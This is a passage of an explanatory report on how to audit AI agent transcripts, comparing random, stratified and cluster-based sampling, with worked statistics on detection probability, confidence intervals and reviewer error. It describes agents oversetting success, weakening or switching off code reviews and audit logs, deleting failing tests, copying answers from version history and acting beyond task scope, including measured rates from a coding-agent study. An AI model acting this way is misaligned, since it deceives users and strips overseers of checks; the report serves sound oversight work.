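# Auditing AI agents by behavior cluster or by random sample

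## The audit problem and its basic terms

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task with some independence. It calls tools such as a web browser or a command line, reads the results, chooses its next step, and repeats this until it stops. Organizations that run agents usually record this activity, and auditors examine the records to find out whether the agents misbehaved, in what way, and how often. The records hold far more text than people can read, so an auditor has to select a small part of them, and that selection largely determines what the audit can find. The auditor can choose records at random, or have an algorithm group them by similar behavior and then either spread the reviews over the groups or concentrate them where trouble seems likely. The two approaches can also be combined.

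### What a trajectory contains, and why nobody reads them all

A trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's reasoning, messages, tool calls and results on one task. The transcript is its written record. People in the field use these terms loosely, and Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms. Logs often contain other data about the run as well. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists timestamps, error codes and counts of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

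A transcript can mislead a reader about what happened. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but whether it did depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Audits count harmful episodes, and because transcripts can mislead, the term needs a fairly demanding definition. A harmful episode is a trajectory that a careful reviewer with full context would judge to contain the misbehavior the audit looks for.

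Transcripts are long because every file an agent opens and every line a command prints can end up in them. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) measured 3,973 runs of coding agents on a standard set of software-repair tasks and found an average of 35,664 lines and about 3.05 million characters per run, roughly equivalent to half a million English words. One pairing of agent software and model averaged 144,587 lines. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that a long task can produce more than 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to a given failure. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examined a much longer transcript, from a single research run of almost 13 million tokens. The main agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents, which produced 89% of the text.

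Transcripts are hard to review because they are long and because they list events in order. A reviewer may need to compare two entries that are far apart, such as an instruction near the beginning and an action hours later. *Atlas* (2026) describes researchers who built their own tables and graphs of a run because they could not easily find what they wanted to know in the log.

Auditors also face a large number of runs. One Anthropic study of coding work covers about 400,000 sessions over seven months. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents processed tens of millions of trajectories in five months and raised moderate-severity alerts on about 1,000 conversations, many of them from deliberate internal tests. Pilditch and colleagues call this a human attention bottleneck, because reviewers' time cannot grow in proportion to the volume of transcripts. An AI model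 can read the transcripts that people have no time for, but screening every transcript this way has its own costs, and close human reading remains scarce. The review budget, n, is the number of trajectories that people can read closely, and N is the number on record.

### Two goals

*A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), makes defining the purpose of the analysis the first step. An audit of misbehavior usually has one of two purposes, which call for different samples.

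An auditor may want to know how common a known misbehavior is. For example, a company may know that its agents sometimes act outside the scope of their task, but not whether this happens in one run in a hundred or one in ten thousand. It needs to estimate the prevalence, p, the share of all trajectories that are harmful episodes. A good plan for this goal produces an estimate close to the true share, with an accurate margin of error.

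Alternatively, the auditor may want to find at least one case of something rare or something nobody has thought to look for. A single confirmed case can be enough to close a security hole or write an automatic check for the future. For this goal, the auditor judges a plan by its detection probability, the chance that the reviewed set contains at least one harmful episode. OpenAI has run such a search on production conversations, using a drop in the user's mood only to direct the search. AI judges picked out conversations in which the user's mood had worsened, checked whether the model had done anything to cause it, and clustered the findings into themes.

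Auditors of public money made the same distinction long before AI agents existed. GAO's *Using Statistical Sampling* (1992), a manual from the office that audits the US government for Congress, allows evaluators to pick cases by judgment when they only want to show that a program is vulnerable to fraud. They cannot use those cases to estimate how much fraud there is. For rare events, the manual describes discovery sampling, a random sample large enough to have a stated chance of including at least one case if cases occur at a stated rate. If five of 500 files contain errors, an evaluator must examine 225 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five. Discovery sampling does not normally yield an estimated rate.

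A detection probability is also a forecast made before the review. *Confidence Probability versus Detection Probability*, a paper on inspecting inventories, distinguishes the forecast "we will detect the existence of more than 5 defective items" from the conclusion an inspector draws after a clean sample, that the inventory probably holds no more than five. An audit report that confuses the two can easily claim too much.

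When the kind of harm is unknown, a reviewer may see the evidence and still miss it, a problem that does not arise in the inventory case. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes coding agents that looked up the correct answer in a project's version history and copied it. An AI judge shown such an action rated it a routine step of the investigation. It recognized the problem only when it also had the issue report, which indicated what to look for. People are presumably better at this, but they can make the same mistake. A detection probability is therefore only the chance that a harmful episode reaches a reviewer, who may still fail to recognize it.

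A plan can serve one of these goals well and the other badly. Dubois and colleagues advise analysts who explore logs to oversample rare but critical categories, and give the example of mental health crises that make up 5% of conversations. This is sensible advice for someone who needs to see such cases, but if crises then fill half of the sample, their raw proportion overstates their frequency tenfold, and the analyst has to correct for the oversampling.

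### Sampling vocabulary

The sampling frame is the list of recorded trajectories from which the auditor draws a sample. It may not include everything the agents did, and GAO calls the difference the sampling gap. Gaps arise easily in agent logs. Dubois and colleagues filter out incomplete runs in their worked example, which is reasonable for assessing an agent's skill. In an audit for misbehavior, the same step could remove runs that an operator cut short because something was going wrong. No sampling method can recover a trajectory that is missing from the frame.

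In simple random sampling, the auditor draws trajectories from the whole frame by lot, so that every possible set of n trajectories has the same chance of selection. An auditor who reads whichever transcripts are at the top of the folder is taking an unplanned judgment sample, not a random one.

The inclusion probability is the chance that a given trajectory is chosen for review under a stated plan. These chances may differ between trajectories, but according to GAO, statistical sampling requires that the auditor know each one and that none be zero. The auditor can then correct for unequal chances by counting a trajectory with a one-in-ten chance of selection as ten trajectories in the estimate, and one with an even chance as two. Random selection also helps when the subject of an audit might adapt to it. GAO warns that an employee who learns an evaluator's habits can arrange the files to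 hide evidence of fraud, but moving a file doesn't change its chance of selection in a random draw.

Strata are non-overlapping groups that together cover the whole frame. In stratified sampling, the auditor draws trajectories at random from every stratum, makes an estimate for each stratum, and combines the estimates, weighting them by stratum size. GAO recommends strata whose members are as alike as possible in the characteristic under study. For an audit, this means alike in how often they are harmful, which is not quite the same as alike in subject or wording.

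### Two meanings of "cluster"

The word "cluster" has nearly opposite meanings in the two fields this problem involves. In survey statistics, cluster sampling means drawing some groups at random and examining all or many of their members. "Whole-group sampling" is a plainer name for the method. The groups usually exist already, such as households or counties. In one example from the GAO manual, paid invoices are tied up in 2,100 bundles, and the evaluators open 40 of them. This saves labor, but GAO describes the resulting estimates as usually much less precise than those from a simple random sample of the same size. Members of a group tend to resemble each other, so the tenth invoice in a bundle may add little information to the first nine.

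In machine learning, a clustering algorithm groups similar items together. A behavior cluster is a group of trajectories or actions formed in this way. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), for instance, describes a system that clusters individual steps of agent runs. After clustering, the auditor must still choose which trajectories to read. If the auditor samples from every cluster, the clusters are strata, and precision usually improves. If the auditor draws a few clusters and reads only those, the plan is whole-group sampling, applied to groups whose members are alike by design.

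A dozen invented trajectories make the difference visible. Numbers 1 to 6 are code edits, all harmless. Numbers 7 to 12 are changes to access permissions, and four of these are harmful. The true prevalence is four in twelve, or 33%. The auditor, who does not know this, can read six, and considers three plans:

- whole-group sampling: toss a coin and read one entire cluster;
- simple random sampling: draw any six of the twelve;
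- stratified sampling: draw three from each cluster.

| Plan | Estimates it can produce | Chance of hitting 33% exactly | Chance of reading a harmful episode | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-group | 0% or 67% | 0% | 50% | 5.5 |
| Simple random | 0%, 17%, 33%, 50% or 67% | 45% | 97% | 1 |
| Stratified | 17%, 33% or 50% | 60% | 100% | 0.55 |

The last column gives the design effect, which is the variance of an estimate under a plan divided by the variance under simple random sampling of the same size. Because the estimates here are unbiased, their variance is their average squared error. Under all three plans, every trajectory has an inclusion probability of one half, and the estimates average to the correct 33%. The plans differ in which trajectories can appear together in a sample. The coin toss gives the reviewer six near-duplicates, and the stratified draw rules out a sample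 made up mostly of code edits.

The result depends on how the groups relate to the harm. Suppose the same twelve trajectories come in two daily batches, each with three code edits and three permission changes, two of them harmful. Reading one entire batch gives the true harm rate of 33% every time. Stratifying by batch gains almost nothing, with a 44% chance of matching the true rate exactly, against 45% for the simple random draw. Whole-group sampling works best when each group resembles the whole population, and stratification works best when the groups differ sharply from one another. If the clustering algorithm has worked, behavior clusters differ in this way and so suit stratification.

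### A running example

This report compares audit plans using a larger example with fixed numbers. A company has recorded 100,000 trajectories and can closely review only 500 of them. An algorithm has sorted the trajectories into four behavior clusters. The known misbehavior is acting outside the scope of the task, and its true rate in each cluster is given below. The auditor can see the cluster sizes but not these rates.

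| Behavior cluster | Trajectories | Share harmful | Harmful episodes | Average number in a simple random sample of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine code edits | 70,000 | 0.1% | 70 | 350 |
| Data analyses | 20,000 | 0.5% | 100 | 100 |
| Deployments | 8,000 | 2% | 160 | 40 |
| Permission changes | 2,000 | 20% | 400 | 10 |
| All | 100,000 | 0.73% | 730 | 500 |

Besides the 730, another 20 of the 100,000 trajectories contain a different kind of harm. Nobody at the company has a description of it, and the auditor does not know which clusters these trajectories are in. They are 0.02% of the frame and are not counted in the 0.73% prevalence.

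More than half of the known harm is in the smallest cluster, which would receive only about ten of the 500 reviews in a simple random sample. The whole sample would contain between three and four harmful episodes on average, too few for a reliable estimate. An auditor who suspected permission changes from the start could use all 500 reviews on that cluster and would find about 100 harmful episodes. Few methods would find more cases, but the resulting 20% harm rate is about 27 times too high as an estimate for the whole company. Weighting cannot correct it, because trajectories in the other three clusters had an inclusion probability of zero.

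The 20 unknown cases are harder to find under both plans. A simple random sample contains an average of 0.1 of them, so it will usually miss them all. If all 20 are among the routine code edits, the auditor who reads only permission changes will not find any.

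## What a random sample of transcripts can show

Simple random sampling is the baseline for judging other audit plans. An auditor can calculate its detection probability and margin of error in advance, without knowing anything about how the agents behave.

### The chance of including a harmful episode

A trajectory drawn at random is harmless with probability 1 − p, where p is the prevalence. If the auditor makes n independent draws, all of them are harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the detection probability is

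1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), a planning table from the US agency that inspects meat and poultry, uses this formula. It gives 300 samples for a 95% chance of catching a violation that affects 1% of the population, and 2,995 for one that affects 0.1%. A problem that is ten times rarer therefore takes about ten times as many samples to catch.

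Independent draws could pick the same transcript twice, which an auditor would avoid. The exact calculation allows for this. If K of the N trajectories are harmful, the first draw is harmless with probability (N − K)/N. If it is, the next is harmless with probability (N − K − 1)/(N − 1), and so on for n draws. The detection probability is one minus the product of these fractions:

1 − [(N − K)/N] × [(N − K − 1)/(N − 1)] × … × [(N − K − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)]

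Statisticians call this the hypergeometric model. *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, guidance from the US national laboratory PNNL, applies it to problems such as searching for contamination and requires a yes-or-no result for each item. Auditors therefore need a rule for borderline transcripts before they start reading.

The two formulas differ noticeably only when the sample is a large part of the frame. GAO's evaluator had to examine 225 of 500 files to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of five errors. The simpler formula gives about 300. In the running example, the auditor reads only 500 of 100,000 trajectories, and both formulas give a 9.5% chance of including at least one of the 20 harmful episodes. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor would have to read about 13,900 trajectories by the exact formula, nearly 28 times the budget. The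 table gives exact results for this and other levels of harm.

| Harmful episodes in 100,000 | Average number in 500 reviews | Chance that 500 reviews include at least one | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (2%) | 10 | over 99.9% | about 150 |
| 730 (0.73%) | 3.65 | 97% | about 410 |
| 100 (0.1%) | 0.5 | 39% | about 2,950 |
| 20 (0.02%) | 0.1 | 9.5% | about 13,900 |
| 1 (0.001%) | 0.005 | 0.5% | 95,000 |

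If harm is rare and the sample is a small fraction of all transcripts, the chance that a random sample of n transcripts misses every harmful one is about e^(−np), where p is the fraction of all transcripts that are harmful. When the sample would contain three harmful transcripts on average (np = 3), the chance of finding at least one is about 95%. The total number of transcripts hardly matters. At the same prevalence, reviewing 500 transcripts is about as likely to find a harmful one among ten million as among 100,000.

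### When the sample is clean

An auditor who reads 500 random transcripts and finds nothing can use the same formula to put an upper limit on the prevalence. The limit is the prevalence at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. With 500 reviews, the upper 95% limit is 0.6%, or about 600 harmful trajectories in 100,000.

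*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons when some were claiming that their keyhole operations had no deaths or complications. It credits the formula to Hanley and applies it to series of more than 30 patients.

The upper limit will sometimes be below the true prevalence. In the running example, the known misbehavior has a prevalence of 0.73%, and about one sample in 40 will contain none of it. An auditor who drew such a sample would report an upper limit of 0.6%. The method keeps the probability of this kind of error to at most 5%.

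The sample will contain none of the 20 unknown episodes about 90% of the time. From a clean sample, the auditor can conclude only that there are probably no more than about 600 such episodes. The same result would be unsurprising if there were none, or 200.

Financial auditors use this arithmetic in discovery sampling, a procedure that GAO describes. The evaluator decides what rate of error or fraud would be intolerable, looks up the sample size in a published table, and examines randomly selected items until one contains an error or the sample runs out. If errors are more common than the intolerable rate, the search tends to end early, which saves work. If the sample contains no errors, the evaluator concludes that the error rate is below the intolerable rate. An auditor who can review 500 agent transcripts can run this test for an intolerable rate of about 0.6%.

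A single confirmed error proves that the problem exists, and it can justify GAO's next step, which is to extend the review. Contrary to GAO's manual, it does not prove that the error rate is at least the intolerable rate. If only one of the 500 files were bad, the rate would be 0.2%, below the intolerable 1%, but a sample of 225 would still have a 45% chance of including that file. An auditor who also wants to estimate the rate should read the whole sample, because stopping at the first error gives an estimate that is too high on average.

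### When the sample contains some cases

Suppose a reviewer in the running example finds four cases of the known misbehavior in 500 random transcripts. The estimated prevalence is 4/500, or 0.8%, and the auditor needs a range around it.

Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, set the upper limit of a 95% interval at the prevalence where only 2.5% of samples would contain four cases or fewer, and the lower limit at the prevalence where only 2.5% would contain four or more. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives both limits as quantiles of beta distributions, which standard statistical software can compute. If x is the number of cases found in a sample of n transcripts, the lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1) and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x).

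For four cases in 500, the interval runs from 0.22% to 2.04%, or from about 220 to 2,040 trajectories in 100,000. Statisticians call the interval exact because it contains the true prevalence in at least 95% of repeated samples, whatever that prevalence is. With no cases in 500, its upper end is 0.74%, compared with 0.6% under the rule of three. The interval's upper end is higher because it is two-sided and divides the 5% risk of error between its two ends, while the rule of three puts all of it at the top. An audit report should state which method it uses.

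Exact intervals are usually wider than they need to be. By Thulin's formula, exactness adds roughly 1/n to their average length, or 0.2 percentage points for 500 reviews. The Wilson score interval, a shorter approximation that statisticians often recommend, runs from 0.31% to 2.04% for the same four cases, but its coverage can fall below 95% at some prevalences. The textbook formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is a poor choice here because its coverage is erratic and because it gives a clean sample an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies proof that no harm exists. Some regulators require exact intervals, and an auditor who has to defend a claim about safety has good reason to use them too.

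Estimating a low prevalence precisely takes many reviews. At a prevalence of 0.73%, the exact confidence interval from 500 reviews is about 1.7 percentage points wide on average. Narrowing it to half a percentage point would take about 4,850 reviews, according to Thulin's sample-size formula.

### Correcting for the reviewer's mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer judges every transcript correctly. Professional auditors treat the accuracy of such judgments as a separate matter from sampling. According to PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a US standard for auditing company accounts, evaluating a sample strictly speaking concerns only whether it contains a proportionate share of errors, not how the auditor treats them.

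Suppose a reviewer recognizes 80% of the harmful episodes that come up. The chance that a random draw produces a recognized case falls from p to 0.8p, so the chance of finding one of the 20 unknown episodes in 500 reviews falls from 9.5% to about 7.7%. The upper limit from a clean sample rises from 0.6% to 0.75%. The auditor would need about 17,400 reviews for a 95% chance of finding an unknown episode.

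These figures assume that the reviewer has the same 80% chance of recognizing each harmful episode. In practice, a reviewer may recognize all the blatant cases and none of the subtle ones. That reviewer would find more blatant cases by reading more transcripts, but would never find the subtle ones.

False alarms push the estimated rate in the other direction, and when harm is rare they can easily outnumber the real cases. Call the share of harmful episodes that the reviewer recognizes s, for sensitivity, and the share of harmless trajectories that the reviewer wrongly calls harmful f. The rate the reviewer reports, r, will on average be

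r = s × p + f × (1 − p)

With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of only 1%, the true prevalence of 0.73% turns into a reported rate of 1.58%. The 500 reviews produce about three real cases and five false alarms. Solving the equation for p gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the estimator to HIV tests among pregnant women in East Africa. Of 225 participants, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In earlier data, the test had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a false-alarm rate of 3.1%. Correcting for these rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that error comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

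The correction removes the bias but increases the random error. In the running example, a perfect reviewer's estimate has a standard error of 0.38 percentage points. With the imperfect reviewer, the standard error after correction is 0.71 points, even if s and f are known exactly. The corrected estimate can also be negative. If the reviewer reports four cases in 500 and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the formula gives −0.25%. Either the sample contained unusually few false alarms or the assumed false-alarm rate is too high.

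Researchers apply the same formula to AI models that grade transcripts, as in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s − f is small, that is, when the judge hardly distinguishes harmful from harmless work. The correction fails completely if the judge flags nothing, because when r is zero the formula gives zero or a negative number for any judge that does better than chance, whatever the true rate is. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), an automated check flagged none of 100 conversations with a food-ordering agent, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

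A human audit can remove most false alarms more directly by having a second person check every reported case, which in the running example means rereading about eight transcripts. If the second reader rejects all the false alarms and keeps all the real cases, the auditor only has to divide the confirmed rate by 0.8, and the standard error falls to 0.43 points. This check matters more when the harm is rarer. *The First Positive* (2022) describes a medical test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test gives a false alarm for one healthy person in 13,000, only 4.9% of positive results are correct.

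Checking reported cases does not reveal the ones reviewers missed. To estimate sensitivity, an auditor needs transcripts known to be harmful, and a random sample of 500 contains too few. The auditor could mix confirmed cases from past incidents into the reviewers' queue without telling them. Edwards and colleagues stress that error rates have to carry over from the validation data to the main study. If past incidents are more blatant than the cases still hidden in the logs, as they may well be, this test would overstate the reviewers' sensitivity.

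### How common misbehavior is in real coding sessions

How much these limits matter depends on how common the misbehavior is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organization Transluce, measured two behaviors in about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own use of agents. The first behavior, "overselling success," means making the work look better to the user than it is, for example by reporting that tests passed when the agent never ran them. The second, "monitor evasion," means weakening a check on the work without the user's permission, for example by switching off a required code review.

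Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions using a detailed rubric for each behavior. It marked a case as severe if the misbehavior was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code into production. To develop the rubrics, the team tried them on 100 randomly chosen sessions, checked the cases marked severe, and compared the verdicts with a small hand-labeled set. A second AI model then argued against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it. The team reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics.

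| Source of sessions | Behavior | Sessions judged | Any degree | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce | Monitor evasion | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Transluce | Overselling | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

At the SWE-chat rates, 500 random reviews would include about ten severe cases of each behavior. That is more than enough to show that the problem exists and enough to estimate its rate roughly, since ten cases in 500 give an exact interval from 1.0% to 3.6%. In Transluce's own sessions, severe overselling occurs at a rate of about 0.1%, so 500 random reviews would have only about a 39% chance of including a case. An auditor therefore can't assume that a rate measured in one organization's logs applies to another's.

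The judge's errors affect these percentages. Under its rubrics, the judge should mark a case as severe only on strong evidence and treat anything unknown as not severe. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that lies by omission were hard to catch because the judge had to check the entire transcript for something that was absent. Both suggest that the severe rates are more likely too low than too high, although some cases marked severe may be false alarms.

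One SWE-chat user accounts for 41 severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half of the total, possibly because that user's sessions contained explicit code review rules that the agents could break. Many other sessions had no check to evade. Because so many cases come from one user, the 1.9% rate is a weak guide to other users. This does not bias a random sample of SWE-chat, but in a sample of 500, about four of the ten severe evasion cases would come from that user.

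### When random sampling is enough

Whether a random sample is large enough depends mainly on how many harmful episodes it is likely to contain. If the expected number is three, there is a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the sample contains ten, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about half the estimate to nearly twice the estimate. Reviewing 500 transcripts therefore gives at least a 95% chance of finding a harmful episode if the prevalence is 0.6% or more, and a rough estimate of the rate if it is about 2%. An auditor with reason to expect rates like these may need only a random sample.

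The main advantage of a random sample is that the auditor needs no theory of where the harm lies. The sample has the same 9.5% chance of including at least one of the 20 unknown episodes whether they are all routine code edits or are scattered over the four clusters, and no other way of choosing the same number of transcripts can guarantee a better chance. The prevalence estimate is also unbiased if the reviewer judges correctly, and its error is measurable. The auditor can use the same 500 transcripts to estimate rates of several kinds of misbehavior, including kinds they think of later, though someone would have to reread the transcripts.

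These guarantees require a random draw. GAO also accepts systematic selection, in which the auditor picks a random starting point and takes items at a fixed interval, such as every 200th trajectory in a list of 100,000. This can produce an unrepresentative sample if the list has a regular pattern. GAO's example is a payroll on which every 25th employee is a supervisor, so taking every 25th name selects either only supervisors or none. Agent logs can have similar patterns if scheduled jobs run at fixed times. GAO also forbids replacing missing items. An auditor who cannot open a selected transcript should report it as missing, since unreadable records may differ from the rest.

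A random sample is an inefficient way to collect cases for repair. In the running example, the auditor reads 500 transcripts to find three or four known harmful episodes. Only about two of those come from permission changes, the cluster with most of the harm. GAO calls a sample corrective if it locates as many errors as possible, and suggests drawing most or all of the sample from the items most likely to contain errors.

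## Grouping trajectories by behavior

To read more of the trajectories that are likely to be harmful, an auditor must first divide the sampling frame into groups with different rates of harm. Logs rarely include such groups. A clustering algorithm can create them, but trajectories can be similar in many ways, most of them unrelated to harm.

### Hidden subgroups in medical images

Researchers testing medical AI studied a related problem before AI agents were common. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on patients with a chest drain and 0.77 on those without one. A drain is the usual treatment, so the model was weakest on untreated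 patients, who are in the most danger. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, and the good results on these hid the poor results on the rest. They call this problem hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain important subgroups that nobody has labeled.

The team also tried to find the subgroups by clustering the model's internal representations of the images. This partly worked for collapsed lungs, where drains appeared in 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors and 84% of those in a cluster with few. On X-rays of bones and joints, the method hardly separated the known subgroups.

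Later tools automated this search, called slice discovery. A slice is a group of examples that share a characteristic, and the tools look for slices on which a model does badly. George, the method in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), also clusters a model's internal representations. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) turns each input into a list of numbers, groups inputs with similar content and similar errors, and generates a description of each group. In 1,235 tests with a known slice, Domino found the slice 36% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than earlier methods. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues warn that such a tool can give a false sense of security about the slices it misses, and advise users to keep testing on representative data.

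Slice discovery tools can look for patterns in a model's errors because the test images come with correct answers. An auditor of agents doesn't know which trajectories are harmful until someone has read them. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, reduced the labeling work by asking an annotator mainly about the examples whose group was most uncertain. On several slices, they needed only 2–10% of the group-membership labels, but their method also starts from known errors.

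A simpler option is to group trajectories by fields already in the log, such as the repository or the type of task. This takes almost no extra work, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that in medical imaging, important failures do not always correspond to the data developers recorded.

### Choosing what to group

Clustering agent records usually takes five steps: choose a unit, summarize each one, convert the summaries to numbers, run a clustering algorithm, and label the results. *Macro Evals for Agentic Systems*, a worked example that OpenAI published with the consultancy Slalom in May 2026, applies these steps to records of simulated electric car orders. A team of agents handled 1,000 orders and left complete records for 992.

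The unit can be a single action, a trajectory, a session containing several tasks, or everything done under one account.

| Unit | What it brings out | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Action | One harmful command in a long run | Harm that depends on several actions together |
| Trajectory | The agent's overall approach to a task | A brief harmful step |
| Session | Changes in conduct from one task to the next | A problem confined to one task |
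| Account | Repeated misuse, or one user's unusual setup | A single bad run among many |

Larger units can hide rare behavior completely. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) clusters 126 pairings of agent software and model, and describes each pairing by the medians of 16 features, such as which actions its runs contain and when. The medians give a stable picture of how a pairing normally works, but behavior that occurs in only 1% of runs does not show up in them, so this unit would be a poor choice for finding rare harm.

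Small units, such as single actions, create a different problem because results for them don't carry over directly to whole trajectories. *Gym-Anything* (2026) separates the share of steps that show a behavior from the share of trajectories that show it at least once. If an agent disables a security check in one of 200 steps, the behavior makes up 0.5% of the steps, but the whole trajectory counts as harmful. Clusters of actions also don't divide trajectories into separate groups, because one trajectory can have actions in a dozen clusters. An auditor who draws actions at random and reads the trajectories they come from is about 20 times as likely to read a given trajectory with 200 actions as one with ten. The auditor can correct for this with weights, or assign each trajectory to a single group, such as the cluster of its rarest action.

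### Summaries and embeddings

Raw transcripts are too long and repetitive to compare directly, so an AI model or a script first summarizes each unit. OpenAI's example reduces each run to its starting conditions, the agents involved, the handoffs between them, any problems flagged during the run, and the outcome. The clustering algorithm can use only what is in the summary, and OpenAI advises that improving the summary usually helps more than adjusting the algorithm. For an audit, the summary should record what the agent did and why.

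A summary of a long trajectory can easily leave out the one step that matters. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions to upgrade a software library, and at action 212 it switches off the audit log because logging slows the tests. "Upgraded the library and got all tests to pass" would be an accurate summary, but clustering by it would group the run with hundreds of harmless upgrades, and no later stage of the analysis could recover the missing fact.

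Auditors can reduce this risk by clustering actions, or by cutting long trajectories into segments and summarizing each one. They can also instruct the summarizer to list every deletion, permission change and disabled check, though this helps only with kinds of harm someone has thought of. For runs already known to have failed, *BankerToolBench* (2026) uses an AI model to find the earliest step where the agent did something clearly wrong and describe the mistake. People then help to group the descriptions.

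The next step converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. The lists often contain thousands of numbers, and many pipelines shorten them before clustering. OpenAI does this with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighboring points close together.

The embedding determines which trajectories count as similar. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) analyzes a mathematical model in which every document is a mixture of topics. In this model, a cluster of embeddings is a set of documents with similar mixtures. Such clusters are useful for sorting documents by subject, but an auditor needs to group trajectories by what the agent did.

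### Subject matter instead of conduct

Suppose 1,000 trajectories come from agents asked to fix failing tests in two codebases, a web shop and a weather model. In most of them, the agent corrected the faulty code, but in 50 it deleted the failing test.

| Codebase | Corrected the code | Deleted the failing test |
|---|---|---|
| Web shop | 570 | 30 |
| Weather model | 380 | 20 |

A summary of a shop trajectory might mention baskets, payments and discounts whether the agent repaired the checkout or deleted its test, while a summary of a weather trajectory would mention pressure grids and rainfall. An algorithm that compares these summaries is likely to produce a shop cluster and a weather cluster, each with a 5% rate of deleted tests. Both clusters would be coherent and easy to name, but stratifying ten reviews across them would give about a 40% chance of finding a deleted test, the same as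 choosing ten at random. If the algorithm grouped the trajectories by conduct, the deleted tests would form the smaller cluster, and one review from it would be enough to find one.

Dar analyzed 10,515 runs in which four agents judged whether warnings from code-scanning software were genuine. Clustering based on embeddings grouped the runs by what the code was about, such as database queries, redirects or container settings. A second method used text patterns to identify what the agent said it was doing, such as tracing data or recovering from an error, and grouped the runs by behavior.

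Telling an embedding model what to look for may not stop it from grouping texts by topic. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, clustered 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. A standard embedding separated problems about time, money and counting. An instruction-following embedding model told to represent the reasoning style produced almost the same three groups.

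Their own method did separate the styles. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can name. The researchers kept only the 500 features most related to step-by-step reasoning. One group contained solutions built around "first" and "then", and another contained arguments built around "so" and "since". The method also records each feature's strongest activation in the text, so averaging doesn't hide a feature that appears only once. This might help auditors find a single harmful step, but the texts in the study had fewer than 2,048 tokens, and a long agent run can have 50 times as many.

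Auditors can also use simpler remedies, such as removing the names of projects, files and libraries from the summaries, as Zhong and colleagues do, or clustering each codebase's trajectories separately so that the subject varies less. Text patterns work well for commands and error messages, which tend to use the same words, but they find only what someone has written a pattern for. *TraceDance* (2026), a system that builds tests from real agent sessions, clusters the sessions by domain and task but relies for behavior on a catalog of 28 predefined families, which cannot include a harm that nobody has described.

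Another approach defines groups in words. In *ClusterFusion* (2025), a language model writes topic definitions based on the data and the user's goal, and texts are then assigned to groups using only these definitions. The paper finds that the assignment step works almost as well as it can, and that writing the right definitions is harder. An auditor looking for unknown harm has the same difficulty.

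Subject clusters are still useful when harm depends on the subject. In Dar's data, all four agents judged some kinds of warning correctly about 25% of the time and others nearly 90% of the time. Clusters based on ordinary embeddings can also reflect conduct. Dar describes a cluster of steps that went beyond the scope users had set, in runs that otherwise completed their tasks. This is an anecdote from the system's users, so it does not show how often clustering misses such violations.

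### Three clustering algorithms

**k-means** requires the auditor to choose the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centers among the embeddings, assigns each item to its nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its items, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It tries to minimize the total squared distance between items and their centers:

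Σ ‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of item i and cᵢ is the center of its cluster. The result depends on the centers' starting positions, which are usually random.

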